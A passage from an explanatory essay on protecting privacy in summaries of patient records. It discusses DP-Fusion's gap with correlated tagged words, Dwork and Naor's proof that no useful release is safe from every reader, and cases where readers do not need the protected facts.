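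DP-Fusion's guarantee covers only tagged words, and it assumes that no group of tagged words reveals anything about another. A drug that implies a disease breaks that assumption. If somebody tags "HIV" but not the drugs that treat it, DP-Fusion can meet its guarantee even though the paraphrase lists those drugs.

### Why no useful release is safe from every reader

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) prove in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that useful releases cannot meet this standard in general.

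In one example, Terry Gross's exact height is a secret, but someone has heard that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This hint reveals little until that average is published from a database. Anyone who heard the hint can then work out Gross's exact height, even if she is not in the database.

The general proof shows how to construct such a hint for almost any useful release. Suppose a release lets its readers work out a digit that nobody could have predicted, and the secret is also a digit. Someone with access to the original data adds the two and writes down only the last digit of the sum as the hint. If the release gives 4 and the secret is 9, the sum is 13 and the hint is 3. The hint alone reveals nothing about the secret, because every digit is still equally likely. A reader who also has the release knows that 4 plus the secret ends in 3, so the secret must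 be 9. The trick still works when the release contains noise, but it requires more elaborate mathematics.

Dwork and Naor wrote that, in protecting statistical databases, "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Their argument doesn't seem to require more than one person's data, so it should also apply to a summary of a single record. An empty summary would be safe because it would give the reader nothing to combine with a hint from another source.

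The theorem rules out a promise of safety against every reader, whatever they know, but a hospital can still protect a summary against readers whose knowledge it has described. The proof shows that a damaging hint exists, but not that any real reader has it, and Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived". Someone must already have access to the secret to construct the hint. The proof also requires the release to contain several times as much unpredictable information as the secret does. The hospital can plan for the nurse at Keller's practice, who is a much more realistic threat than an adversary with a coded hint.

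For statistical databases, Dwork and Naor recommend differential privacy, a weaker standard that a useful release can meet.

### When the reader does not need the protected facts

The best reply to this is that many readers don't need what the hospital wants to hide. If the message and the protected fact are unrelated, the information bound is never above zero, so the summary can be fully useful without leaking anything. A doctor who wants to learn about Erdheim-Chester disease needs none of the five items the hospital chose to protect, such as Keller's name or her plan to sell the practice.

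In Liu and colleagues' study, deleting health or financial details from certain requests did no measurable harm. In the standard Privasis tests, GPT-5 also usually preserved the facts it was told to keep, although they were fairly easy to separate from the protected ones.

The reply works only if the hospital knows what the summary is for, and research databases are meant for questions that nobody has asked yet. Whoever decided to replace the place names in Providence's notes probably did not expect a housing study to need them. Even when a summary doesn't need the protected details, a model can leak them by mistake.

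For Keller's hospital, much depends on who will read the summary. A specialist wants the diagnosis and has little interest in where the patient lives, so the hospital can describe her as a patient over 40, which fits about 30 people. An agency looking for a temporary vet needs the island and the dates but not the diagnosis. The hard case is a health official who must arrange specialist care on the island and needs both the diagnosis and the location. No wording can stop that official from finding out who the patient is, so the hospital has to rely on the official's duty of confidentiality.
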